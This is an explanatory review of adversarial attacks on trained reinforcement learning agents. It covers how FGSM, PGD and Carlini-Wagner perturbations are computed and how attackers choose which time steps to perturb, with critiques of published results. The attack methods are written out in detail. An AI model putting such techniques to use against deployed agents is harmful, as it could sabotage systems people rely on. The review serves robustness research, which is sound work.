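# Choosing when and how to perturb together in adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents

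## How a trained agent is attacked through its observations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, often straight from images. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness: a change to the input too small for a person to notice can completely change the output. Researchers first studied these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, in image classifiers, and by 2017 they were using them against trained agents. Agents still have this weakness. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that deep reinforcement learning agents are susceptible, and tests a new attack on Atari games, simulated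 control tasks and a football simulator.

Unlike a classifier, which handles a single picture, an agent handles a long run of observations, and each action affects what comes next. An attacker therefore has to decide when to interfere as well as what to change. Research on these two decisions uses simulated agents, usually to test how robust they are.

### Pong as a decision problem

Pong is an Atari table tennis game. The agent moves a paddle up or down, scoring a point (reward +1) when the opponent misses the ball and conceding one (reward −1) when it misses. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and +21. One game is an episode of $T$ time steps.

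The state $s_t$ is everything that determines how the game continues from time step $t$, including the score and the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. The observation $x_t$ is what the agent receives. In the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), it consisted of the last four screen images in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Several images are needed because a single one would not show which way the ball is moving. Many papers use $s$ for both state and observation, but the distinction matters when an attacker changes only one of them.

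A policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ on observing $x$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t .$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, $Q$ is high for the move that reaches the ball and low for the others. When the ball is at the far side of the screen, the agent has time to correct a bad move, so all moves have nearly the same $Q$.

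### What the attacker changes

The agent under attack, called the victim, has finished training, and its policy stays fixed. The attacker chooses a time step and adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the observation, so the victim receives $x_t + \delta_t$ and acts on it. The perturbation does not change the true state of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, with a model in which the victim draws its action from the perturbed observation while the environment moves to its next state from the true one. They give the example of a car that steers into a wall because its GPS reading is wrong.

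An observation attack can do harm only by changing the victim's actions. If the victim moves the paddle up with or without the perturbation, the rest of the game is unchanged. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with attacks on the environment's dynamics, where a change at a single time step directly alters the whole future.

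An attacker who could replace the picture at will would have an easy job, and the test would be pointless. Hence the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, the largest size a perturbation may have at one time step. "Size" needs a norm:

- The ℓ∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel. A bound on it lets the attacker change every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$.
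- The ℓ2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary length of the vector of changes. The attacker can spend it on a few pixels or spread it over many.

An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, which are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ bound of 1/255 therefore lets each pixel change by at most one level.

### Computing a perturbation: FGSM and PGD

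*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The idea is easiest to see in a linear function $g(x) = w^\top x$, where adding $\delta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top \delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the output increases most when every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The increase is then $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. For the 28,224 inputs of the Pong agent, if every weight has magnitude 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the output moves by about 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.0017, roughly 168 times less.

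FGSM treats a neural network as linear near the current input, although the network is not linear. For a policy, the calculation at one time step is as follows.

1. Feed the true observation $x$ to the network and note its preferred action $a^\star$.
2. Take the loss $J(x) = -\log \pi(a^\star \mid x)$, which rises as the probability of $a^\star$ falls.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x J$, that is, how the loss responds to each pixel. The network's weights stay as they are.
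4. Set $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$ and hand $x + \delta$ to the victim.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that pixel values outside the permitted range have to be clipped back into it. Attacking a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns estimates of $Q$ and always takes the action with the highest one, requires an extra step. Most tiny changes to the input don't change the agent's choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to turn the $Q$ estimates into probabilities, for the gradient calculation only.

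Step 2 makes two assumptions. The first is that $a^\star$ is a good action. If the victim is badly trained, FGSM may push it towards a better one. The second is that the attacker doesn't care which action replaces $a^\star$. FGSM pushes the victim away from $a^\star$ without selecting a replacement. An attacker who wants a particular replacement can put that action into the loss instead and step so as to raise its probability.

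Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{k}))\right),$$

where $k$ counts refinements of the same observation (no game time passes), $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns the result to the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ bound the projection is simple: any pixel that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.004$ and $\alpha = 0.0015$, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and moves up three times would reach 0.5045, and the projection puts it at 0.504. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss where FGSM's single linear guess goes wrong. FGSM is the case of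 one step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, starting from the true observation.

Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests that better ones are hard to find by gradient. However, they tested image classifiers, using a classification loss. A perturbation that maximises $J$ lowers the probability of $a^\star$ the most, but it may not reduce the victim's score the most. PGD's extra strength also requires more computation. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per observation, while PGD takes tens to hundreds.

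### What the attacker has to know

Both methods need the gradient, which requires access to the network's architecture and weights, called white-box access. This is a lot of access for an attacker, but a developer testing her own agent normally has it. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. She can query the victim with many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which takes hundreds to thousands of queries according to Schott and colleagues. Alternatively, she can train her own agent on the same game, compute perturbations for it and apply them to the victim. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained for the same task.

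### The first attack at every time step

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and two algorithms that learn the policy directly, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes. They applied FGSM at every time step, computing each perturbation independently of the others.

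In many cases, perturbations with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. This bound is about a quarter of one grey level, so the perturbation vanishes when the input is converted to an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker could deliver it only by changing the network's input after the pixel values have been converted to decimals, so the result is rather less striking as a practical threat than as a finding about neural networks.

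They also tried FGSM with other norms, each scaled to allow the same total change as altering every pixel by $\varepsilon$. The ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, was the most damaging at equal $\varepsilon$. For 28,224 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the sum may reach about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong example, the attack used this allowance to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the victim lost the point.

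The attacks harmed DQN agents more than the other two kinds of agent, especially under the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is less well supported than the general fall in return, because each combination of algorithm and game had at most three policies, and A3C on Seaquest had only one. Black-box attacks by transfer did less harm than white-box attacks, and even less when the attacker's own agent was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games.

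*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) tested whether random noise would have the same effect on an A3C agent playing Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while FGSM succeeded with far smaller perturbations (0.001 and 0.005), much as the linear argument predicts.

Zhang and colleagues later attacked a standard DQN agent at every step, using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 1/255. Its average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, meaning it lost every point, and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. An agent's vulnerability depends a good deal on how it was trained. Under the same attack, agents they trained with an added penalty for changing actions under perturbation still scored 21 in Pong, and one of them scored 1,006 in BankHeist.

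### Why limit the number of attack steps

An attack that drives the score to its minimum of −21 doesn't show a tester which moments of the game were dangerous or how little interference would have been enough. Attackers also have reasons to perturb fewer observations. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that perturbing every observation makes detection more likely. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a detector, and one that can recognise a single perturbed image would catch a sparse attack too. A stronger reason is that every attack step requires another round of gradient computations or queries. Attackers may also lack access to some observations. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) considers it unlikely that an adversary could perturb all observations in a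 practical setting.

Most later work sets a step limit $K$, the maximum number of time steps in an episode at which the attacker may apply a perturbation. A time step at which the attacker does so is called an attack step. The choice of attack steps matters, and spreading them out blindly works badly. When Kos and Song applied FGSM to only every tenth frame, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the attack lost most of its effect. Lin and colleagues formulated the choice of steps and perturbations as a single optimisation problem.

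### A changed action and a lost point

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label. For an agent, how often the perturbation changes the action is a poor measure of harm, though this is what FGSM and PGD in effect aim to increase. Pong's controls offer six actions, but Kos and Song found that they amount to three (up, down, stay), so a perturbation can change the action without changing how the paddle moves. Even a change in movement may not matter. In a Pong game shown by Lin and colleagues, a perturbation while the ball was far from the paddle had no effect on the reward, but one shortly before the ball arrived turned "up" into "down", and the agent missed.

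They therefore measure an attack's success by its damage, which is the expected return that the victim loses through a perturbation or a set of them. For a single attack step that turns action $a$ into $a'$ in state $s$, the damage is $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$. Suppose "up" is worth 0.51 and "down" 0.50 when the ball is far away, and they are worth 0.60 and −0.90 when the ball is at the paddle. If a perturbation changes "up" to "down", the victim loses 0.01 points in the first state and 1.5 in the second, although exactly one action changes in each case.

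This formula holds only if the attacker leaves the victim alone afterwards, because $Q^\pi$ assumes that the victim follows its undisturbed policy from the next step on. With several attack steps, the total damage need not equal the sum of the damages each step would do alone. If one perturbation has made the paddle miss, a second one aimed at the same ball is wasted. If the paddle has time to recover from one wrong move, two perturbations in a row may make the victim lose a point when neither would have done so alone. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the trajectory as what distinguishes perturbations in reinforcement learning from those in supervised learning. Because of it, the value of an attack step can depend on what the attacker does at the other steps.

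## The 2017 attacks: one problem solved in two halves

If the value of one attack step depends on the others, an attacker should ideally choose all the attack steps and perturbations together. Lin and colleagues formulated this full problem but judged it too hard to solve, so they chose the attack steps by one method and the perturbations by another. Much of the later research either keeps this division or tries to choose both together.

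### One problem with two kinds of unknown

The attacker has two unknowns at every time step $t$. The binary variable $b_t$ is 1 if $t$ is an attack step and 0 if it isn't, and $\delta_t$ is the perturbation. The victim receives $\bar{x}_t = x_t + b_t\delta_t$, so at a step with $b_t = 0$ it gets the true observation, whatever $\delta_t$ may be. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_T,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t \in \{0,1\} \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t \le K ,$$

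where the victim collects the rewards $r_t$ while acting on the observations $\bar{x}_t$. Lin and colleagues write $\Gamma$ for the step limit $K$ and $L$ for the episode length $T$, and they intend $K$ to be far smaller than $T$.

The problem as printed leaves out the perturbation bound, so the constraint $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$ has to be added. In the experiments, the method that computes the perturbation imposes the bound.

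An attack that treats the $b_t$ and $\delta_t$ as variables of this one problem uses joint selection.

### Why they did not solve it directly

This is a mixed integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables take only whole values (here the $b_t$) and others vary continuously (the $\delta_t$). Deciding which warehouses to open and how much to ship from each is another example. For the continuous variables, a solver can often follow a gradient, changing a value slightly and checking whether the objective rises or falls. That doesn't work for $b_t$, which has no values between attacking and not attacking.

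In the worst case, the solver has to try all $2^T$ ways to divide $T$ time steps into attacked and unattacked ones. Limiting the number of attacked steps can still leave a very large number of combinations. The Pong games in Kos and Song's experiments lasted about 1,250 time steps, which allows about 25 trillion different sets of five attack steps. For each set, the attacker would still have to find the five best perturbations.

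Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that the warehouse problem doesn't have. Opening one warehouse doesn't change the distances from the others, but a perturbation at one step can change the images at later steps. If a perturbation at step 60 of a Pong game sends the paddle down instead of up, the paddle and perhaps the ball will be in a different place afterward, and the image at step 84 won't be the one the attacker planned for. A perturbation prepared for the old image may not work on the new one, and step 84 may no longer be a good moment to attack.

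The attacker's choices affect the victim's actions, so every observation depends on all the attacker's earlier choices. With Pong's three distinct paddle movements, ten time steps allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of movements. Lin and colleagues cite this exponential growth with episode length as a reason for avoiding the full problem. The problem is harder still with an A3C victim, which samples its actions randomly. The same perturbations can then lead to different games, and a list fixed in advance would suit only some of them.

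Lin and colleagues therefore used a heuristic with two parts, one for "when to attack", which sets the $b_t$, and one for "how to attack", which sets the $\delta_t$. The difficulty of the full problem is a fair reason to try this, but they didn't bound how much less damage the heuristic does than an optimal attack, or compare it with an exact solution on a game small enough to have one. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state almost the same problem, find that it has too many variables to solve directly, and also split it into when and how to attack.

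### When to attack: the preference gap

An attack's timing rule determines which time steps become attack steps. Lin and colleagues based the rule for their strategically-timed attack on how strongly the victim prefers one action. They took a strong preference as a sign that the choice matters, as it does in Pong when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

The preference gap $c$ measures this as the difference between the victim's scores for its most and least preferred actions. For an A3C victim, whose network outputs action probabilities, it is

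$$c(x_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid x_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid x_t).$$

It is 0 if the victim finds all actions equally good and 1 if it puts all its probability on a single action. A DQN victim outputs estimates of $Q$, so the attacker first converts them into probabilities with a softmax:

$$c(x_t) = \frac{\max_a e^{Q(x_t,a)/\tau} - \min_a e^{Q(x_t,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q(x_t,a)/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in $Q$ affect the probabilities. Lin and colleagues set it to 1, as Huang and colleagues had done when computing gradients for DQN.

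The attacker then picks a threshold $\beta$ and sets $b_t = 1$ exactly when $c(x_t) \ge \beta$. In the earlier Pong example with two actions, the values are 0.51 and 0.50 when the ball is far away, which gives a gap $c(x_t)$ of 0.005, and 0.60 and −0.90 when the ball is at the paddle, which gives a gap of 0.64. With $\beta = 0.5$, the attacker perturbs only the second observation.

Raising $\beta$ makes attack steps rarer, but it doesn't enforce the step limit, because the attacker can't know in advance how many observations in an episode will pass the threshold. She could count her attack steps and stop at $K$, but moderately important moments early on might use up all $K$ steps before the best moment arrived. Lin and colleagues say only that $\beta$ is related to the limit, and *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the hand-set threshold as a weakness of attacks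 of this type.

A threshold that suits one victim may also be wrong for another. Some of Pong's six controls have identical effects. A policy that is certain to move up but splits its probability evenly between two "up" controls has a gap of only 0.5. For DQN, the scale of the rewards matters as well. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but if there are two actions and their values differ by 0.1, it raises the gap from 0.05 to 0.46.

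Sun and colleagues add that the rule works only for victims that choose from a list of actions. A victim that outputs a steering angle, for example, doesn't rank a list of actions, so there is no most or least preferred action to compare.

### How to attack: forcing the least preferred action

At each attack step, Lin and colleagues look for a perturbation that turns the victim's least preferred action into its most preferred one. This is more demanding than basic FGSM, which only needs to make the victim prefer any different action.

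Both halves of the method use the victim's least preferred action. The preference gap compares it with the most preferred action, and the perturbation then tries to swap the two. For a DQN victim, the difference between the two $Q$ estimates is the estimated damage of that swap, assuming the victim plays on undisturbed afterwards. A large gap is therefore a sensible reason to attack, provided the swap succeeds. The attacker doesn't yet know whether it will, because she decides whether to attack before computing a perturbation. The method is therefore a case of separate selection, in which she chooses the attack steps without looking at the perturbations she will apply there.

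To compute the perturbation, they used a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published in 2016 for image classifiers. With FGSM or PGD, the attacker fixes a perturbation bound and looks for the largest effect inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned this round and looked for the smallest perturbation with a given effect. Applied to a policy, with $a_t^{\min}$ as the least preferred action on the true observation, the problem is

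$$\min_{\delta_t} \|\delta_t\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid x_t + \delta_t) = a_t^{\min} .$$

Lin and colleagues solved it approximately and stopped the optimiser once the perturbation's size fell below 0.007. That is a little under two grey levels of an ordinary image, but seven times the 0.001 bound at which Huang and colleagues had already halved many returns.

They chose this method because it could defeat several of the defences known at the time. But according to Schott and colleagues, it needs thousands to tens of thousands of backward passes through the network to compute each perturbation, while FGSM needs one.

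### A quarter of the time steps

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games (Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command), with victims trained by A3C and by DQN. For each game and training algorithm, they tried several values of $\beta$ and recorded the share of time steps attacked and the victim's return. The lowest share that reduced the return as much as attacking every time step was 25% on average.

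So three quarters of the perturbations in an every-step attack appear to be unnecessary. But the remaining quarter would come to more than 300 attack steps in a Pong game of 1,250 time steps, which Sun and colleagues call "still too heavy".

The comparison also leaves some doubt about how much of the saving is due to the timing rule. Lin and colleagues didn't run a control that attacks a randomly chosen quarter of the steps. They also don't state how they computed the perturbations for the every-step attack in this experiment. They describe that attack as using FGSM when they introduce it, and if they used FGSM here too, some of the timed attack's advantage may come from its stronger perturbations. They found the 25% by trying thresholds and looking at the results, so an attacker who had to fix $\beta$ beforehand might need to attack more steps.

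DQN victims were more vulnerable than A3C victims in most of the games, but not in Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C usually plays Atari games better. This is only a guess, because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides strength, and the attacker computes the preference gap differently for each.

Researchers still use the strategically-timed attack as a baseline, but recent results are less favourable to it. He and colleagues tested it on Breakout, where their DQN victim averaged 356 points without an attack. With white-box access, the strategically-timed attack cut the average to 58, while FGSM at every step cut it to 34. They attribute the strategically-timed attack's weaker result to the difficulty of locating the critical states.

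When they computed the perturbations on a substitute agent instead, the order reversed, with the victim scoring 68 under the strategically-timed attack and 118 under FGSM. Timing alone can hardly explain the reversal, because FGSM perturbs every step, including those the timed attack perturbs. More likely, one kind of perturbation transfers better than the other, which is a reason to be careful with any comparison where the timing rule and the perturbation method may both have changed.

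### Attacking when the victim expects reward

Kos and Song ran a cleaner test of timing, with a different rule. Besides its policy, an A3C agent outputs an estimate of the value $V^\pi(s)$, the return it expects from the current state if it keeps following that policy. The agent uses this estimate during training, and an attacker with white-box access can read it without extra work. Kos and Song perturbed an observation only when the estimate, computed on the true image, was above 1.4. They reasoned that an agent with a high value is close to earning a reward, so this is the time to disturb it.

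On Pong, with FGSM at a bound of 0.001, the rule led to about 120 attack steps per episode, and blindly attacking every tenth frame led to about 125. The attack guided by the value estimate was much more effective, although the perturbation method and the number of attack steps were nearly the same. (Sun and colleagues attribute the 120 steps to the every-tenth-frame method, but Kos and Song attribute them to the value rule.) The result covers one game, one type of victim and one threshold, but it provides the control missing from the 25% figure and shows that choosing the steps well matters even if the perturbation stays the same.

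A state can have a high value but a narrow preference gap. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the victim is sure to score and its value is high, but nothing it does can change the outcome. Perturbing it then is useless, and a DQN attacker using the preference gap would skip the step if the victim's $Q$ estimates were accurate. Conversely, a victim that is about to concede the point unless it makes the right move may have a modest value and a very wide gap. This suggests that the gap is the better guide, but neither group compared the two rules on the same victim.

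Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation only at every tenth frame and applying the old one to the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Consecutive frames of Pong look much alike, so a perturbation made for one apparently still works on the next few. Reusing perturbations cuts the number of gradient computations by a factor of ten, but the attacker still perturbs every frame, so it doesn't help an attacker who can only attack a limited number of time steps.

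### The enchanting attack: planning without choosing steps

Both timing rules use only the current observation. In Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, the attacker aims to lead the victim from its current state to a particular target state $H$ time steps later, for instance to steer a car into an obstacle.

She splits this problem in two as well. First she plans a sequence of actions that leads to the target, as if she could control the victim's actions directly. Then she computes perturbations that make the victim follow the plan. To plan, she needs a prediction model, a neural network trained on recorded play to predict the images that will follow a given sequence of actions. At each time step she does the following.

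1. She samples 2,000 random sequences of $H$ actions and uses the model to predict the final image of each.
2. She ranks the sequences by the ℓ2 distance between the predicted final image and the image of the target state.
3. She keeps the best 400 and adjusts the sampling probabilities to match them. If 300 of the 400 start with "up", the next round of sampling starts with "up" three quarters of the time. She repeats the sampling, ranking and adjustment for several rounds.
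4. From the last round she takes the sequence that ends closest to the target. She computes a perturbation, again with Carlini and Wagner's method, that makes the victim take the first action of this sequence.
5. The victim acts, the game moves on, and she plans again from the new image.

The last step is needed because a perturbation can fail. If the victim doesn't take the planned action, the rest of the plan starts from a state that never occurred. The prediction model needs no information about the victim, which is required only for the perturbations.

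To test the attack, Lin and colleagues paused each game at ten points spread over an episode, played $H$ random actions, and saved each resulting state as a target. Then they returned to the paused state and tried to lure the victim to the target. They counted a trial as a success if the final image was within a fixed distance of the target image. For $H$ below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the model predicted the images less accurately.

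These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of harm. A state reached by random actions needn't be bad for the victim, and Lin and colleagues didn't report how the attack affected the victim's return. They also didn't report how often an undisturbed victim ends up near the target, which could be fairly often when $H$ is small, because the screen has had little time to change. Sun and colleagues doubt that the approach can work over long stretches, because predicting and controlling a victim's behaviour gets harder with every step.

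The enchanting attack also isn't sparse. The attacker computes a perturbation at each of the $H$ time steps, so $b_t = 1$ throughout, and plans only which actions to force. The strategically-timed attack selects individual steps but ignores what follows them, and Lin and colleagues didn't combine the two attacks.

### What the split bought

The case for separate selection is mostly practical. To apply the preference gap, the attacker runs the victim's network once per time step and subtracts one number from another. Finding a perturbation takes much more computation, and she does it only at the attack steps.

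How much computation this saves depends on the perturbation method. Schott and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the attacker uses FGSM in an episode of 1,000 time steps, attacking every step takes the equivalent of 3,000 forward passes. A timed attack that perturbs only 250 steps takes the equivalent of 1,750, because it needs one forward pass at each of the 1,000 steps plus the equivalent of three more at each attacked step. This saves less than half the computation, although the number of attacked steps falls by three quarters. With an iterative method that needs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per perturbation, the totals are 3 million and 751,000, so timing the attack reduces computation almost fourfold.

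The attacker can also make this decision online, during a game that she can't pause or repeat. She needs the current observation and the victim's action scores, but no prediction model and no copy of the environment to try things out in. The enchanting attack needs much more computation because it plans ahead. With $H = 40$ and a model that predicts one frame at a time, a single round of sampling takes 80,000 predicted frames, and the attacker has to run several rounds before each perturbation.

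The timing rules and perturbation methods can also be recombined. Lin and colleagues paired the preference gap with Carlini and Wagner's method, and Kos and Song paired a value threshold with FGSM, but either timing rule would work with the other perturbation method or with PGD. A researcher can therefore test a new timing rule without changing how the attack computes its perturbations.

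## Better timing rules with the perturbation method left unchanged, 2019 to 2023

The preference gap takes little computation, but it depends on a single observation and does not account for what follows a wrong action. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups kept timing separate from perturbation and tried to improve the timing. Some replaced the gap with another formula computed from the victim's output. Sun and colleagues went further, first by predicting what a wrong action would lead to and then by training a network to choose when to attack. Most of these attacks used FGSM or Carlini and Wagner's method to compute perturbations, and the attacker still chose the attack steps before computing the perturbations.

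### Entropy in place of the preference gap

The preference gap uses only the highest and lowest action probabilities. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, used all of them, through the entropy of the victim's action distribution. For $m$ actions, the normalised entropy is

$$\zeta(x_t) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid x_t).$$

The entropy $\zeta(x_t)$ is 0 if the victim puts all its probability on one action and 1 if it spreads it evenly over all actions. The attacker sets $b_t = 1$ when $\zeta(x_t)$ is below a threshold $\zeta^*$, meaning the victim is confident. In Pong, the entropy was low when the ball was close to the paddle and high when it was far away.

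The two measures can disagree. Suppose one policy splits its probability evenly between two of six actions, and another gives one action 0.5 and the other five 0.1 each. Their preference gaps are similar, at 0.5 and 0.4, but their entropies are 0.39 and 0.84. Entropy distinguishes a victim that has ruled out four actions from one that has ruled out none. Pong's duplicate controls are still a problem, because the first victim's two remaining actions could both move the paddle up.

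Qu and colleagues are an exception because they also changed the perturbation. Their attacker has only black-box access and may alter one to ten pixels, each to any brightness. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates, searches for pixel changes that make some other action more probable than the original. It stops when it succeeds or after 400 queries.

They attacked agents trained by DQN and three algorithms that learn a policy directly (PPO, A2C and ACKTR) on six Atari games. Their most striking result is for a DQN agent playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Games lasted 535 frames on average, and changing one pixel in an average of six frames, or about 1%, cut the return from 224 to 13.7. But a Breakout player has five lives, so six attacked frames are slightly more than one per life. With the same settings,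 the attack on the PPO agent used 27 frames.

As with the preference gap, a threshold that suits one victim may not suit another. On Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents' returns hardly changed until the threshold was close to 1. In the earlier Pong example, where the two actions are worth 0.60 and −0.90, a softmax gives an entropy of 0.69 even with the ball at the paddle, so a threshold of 0.5 would skip a step at which a wrong move loses 1.5 points. Qu and colleagues compared thresholds with one another, but not with random timing or the preference gap, so their results don't show that entropy is the better rule.

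### Weights that carry over from earlier steps

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the timing rule depend on the history of the episode. They adapted the weighted majority algorithm, a method for combining the advice of several experts, and treated each of the victim's $d$ actions as an expert. Every action starts with weight 1. At each time step the attacker computes

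$$c_t = \frac{\max_i w_{t,i}\,e^{-Q(x_t,a_i)} - \min_i w_{t,i}\,e^{-Q(x_t,a_i)}}{\sum_i w_{t,i}\,e^{-Q(x_t,a_i)}},$$

attacks if $c_t$ exceeds a threshold, and then multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta Q(x_t,a_i)}$, with $\eta = \sqrt{2\log d / T}$.

With equal weights, this is the preference gap with the sign of $Q$ reversed, which matters when there are more than two actions. If four actions are worth 1, 1, 1 and −3, the ordinary gap is only 0.33, because the victim's preference is split among three equally good actions. With the sign reversed, the gap is 0.93, because one action is much worse than the others. Reversing the sign seems sensible for an attacker who can force the worst action.

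The weights are harder to justify. With four actions and 1,000 time steps, $\eta$ is about 0.05. If one action is worth 0.1 less than another on average, its weight is almost 200 times as large by the end of the episode. The score is then close to 1 even when both actions have the same value in the current observation, so the attacker perturbs nearly every step. Yang and colleagues prove a bound that compares the weighted score with that of the best single action, but it doesn't limit how far the chosen attack steps are from the best ones.

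They tested the rule on a simulated robot arm, a banana-collecting game and a simulated toy car, with DQN and A3C victims. At the attack steps they blanked the observation, blurred it with Gaussian noise or applied FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and they averaged the returns over all three. On the arm, the DQN agent scored 30.2 without an attack, 22.8 under randomly timed attacks, 5.2 under the strategically-timed attack and 4.2 under the weighted rule. In the banana game the corresponding scores were 12.1, 10.8, 6.9 and 3.2. The weighted rule gave the lowest return in all six combinations of task and victim.

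These results don't show that the rule's timing is better, because Yang and colleagues report the number of attack steps only for random timing, which they limited to 40 per episode. If the weights grow as the formula implies, the rule may have done better by attacking more often.

### Predicting the result of a wrong action

Sun and colleagues proposed two attacks. In the critical point attack, the attacker predicts the state the victim will reach a few time steps after a forced action and compares it with the state it would have reached otherwise. Like the enchanting attack, this requires a prediction model, which here takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 million frames recorded during the victim's training. For Atari games, it predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image, where the ball's position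 is hard to read.

The attacker also needs a function $D(s)$ that measures how much danger the victim is in. Sun and colleagues designed one for each task because their predictions of the reward, the obvious choice, became inaccurate over longer horizons. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, $D$ is the car's distance from the centre of the road. In Pong and Breakout, it is the distance between the ball and the paddle, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the victim's edge of the screen.

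At time step $t$ the attacker does the following.

1. She predicts the next $M$ states with the victim following its own policy, and computes $D(s_{t+M})$ as a baseline.
2. She lists the possible sequences of $N$ actions, where $N$ is at most $M$.
3. For each sequence she predicts the next $M$ states again, with the listed actions in the first $N$ steps and the victim's own choices after that. This gives a state $s'_{t+M}$.
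4. She scores the sequence by $|D(s'_{t+M}) - D(s_{t+M})|$.
5. If a score exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, she forces that sequence on the victim over the next $N$ steps. Otherwise she waits one time step and starts again.

In TORCS, Sun and colleagues used $N = 1$ and $M = 3$. If the car would be 0.1 from the centre after three undisturbed steps but 0.95 after one sharp turn, the score is 0.85. The attacker lets the victim respond after the forced turn, so a mistake the victim could correct within two steps gets a low score, which no formula computed from a single observation can achieve.

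The computation required grows quickly with $N$. The TORCS experiments tested 200 steering angles, which takes 600 predictions per time step. Two consecutive attack steps would allow 40,000 sequences. Pong's six controls allow only 36 sequences of two actions, so checking them all is easy.

The published algorithm has two weaknesses. According to the text, the attacker picks the most damaging sequence, but the pseudocode returns the first one whose score exceeds $\Delta$. The score is also an absolute difference, so a turn that brings a badly placed car back to the centre can score as highly as one that sends it off the road.

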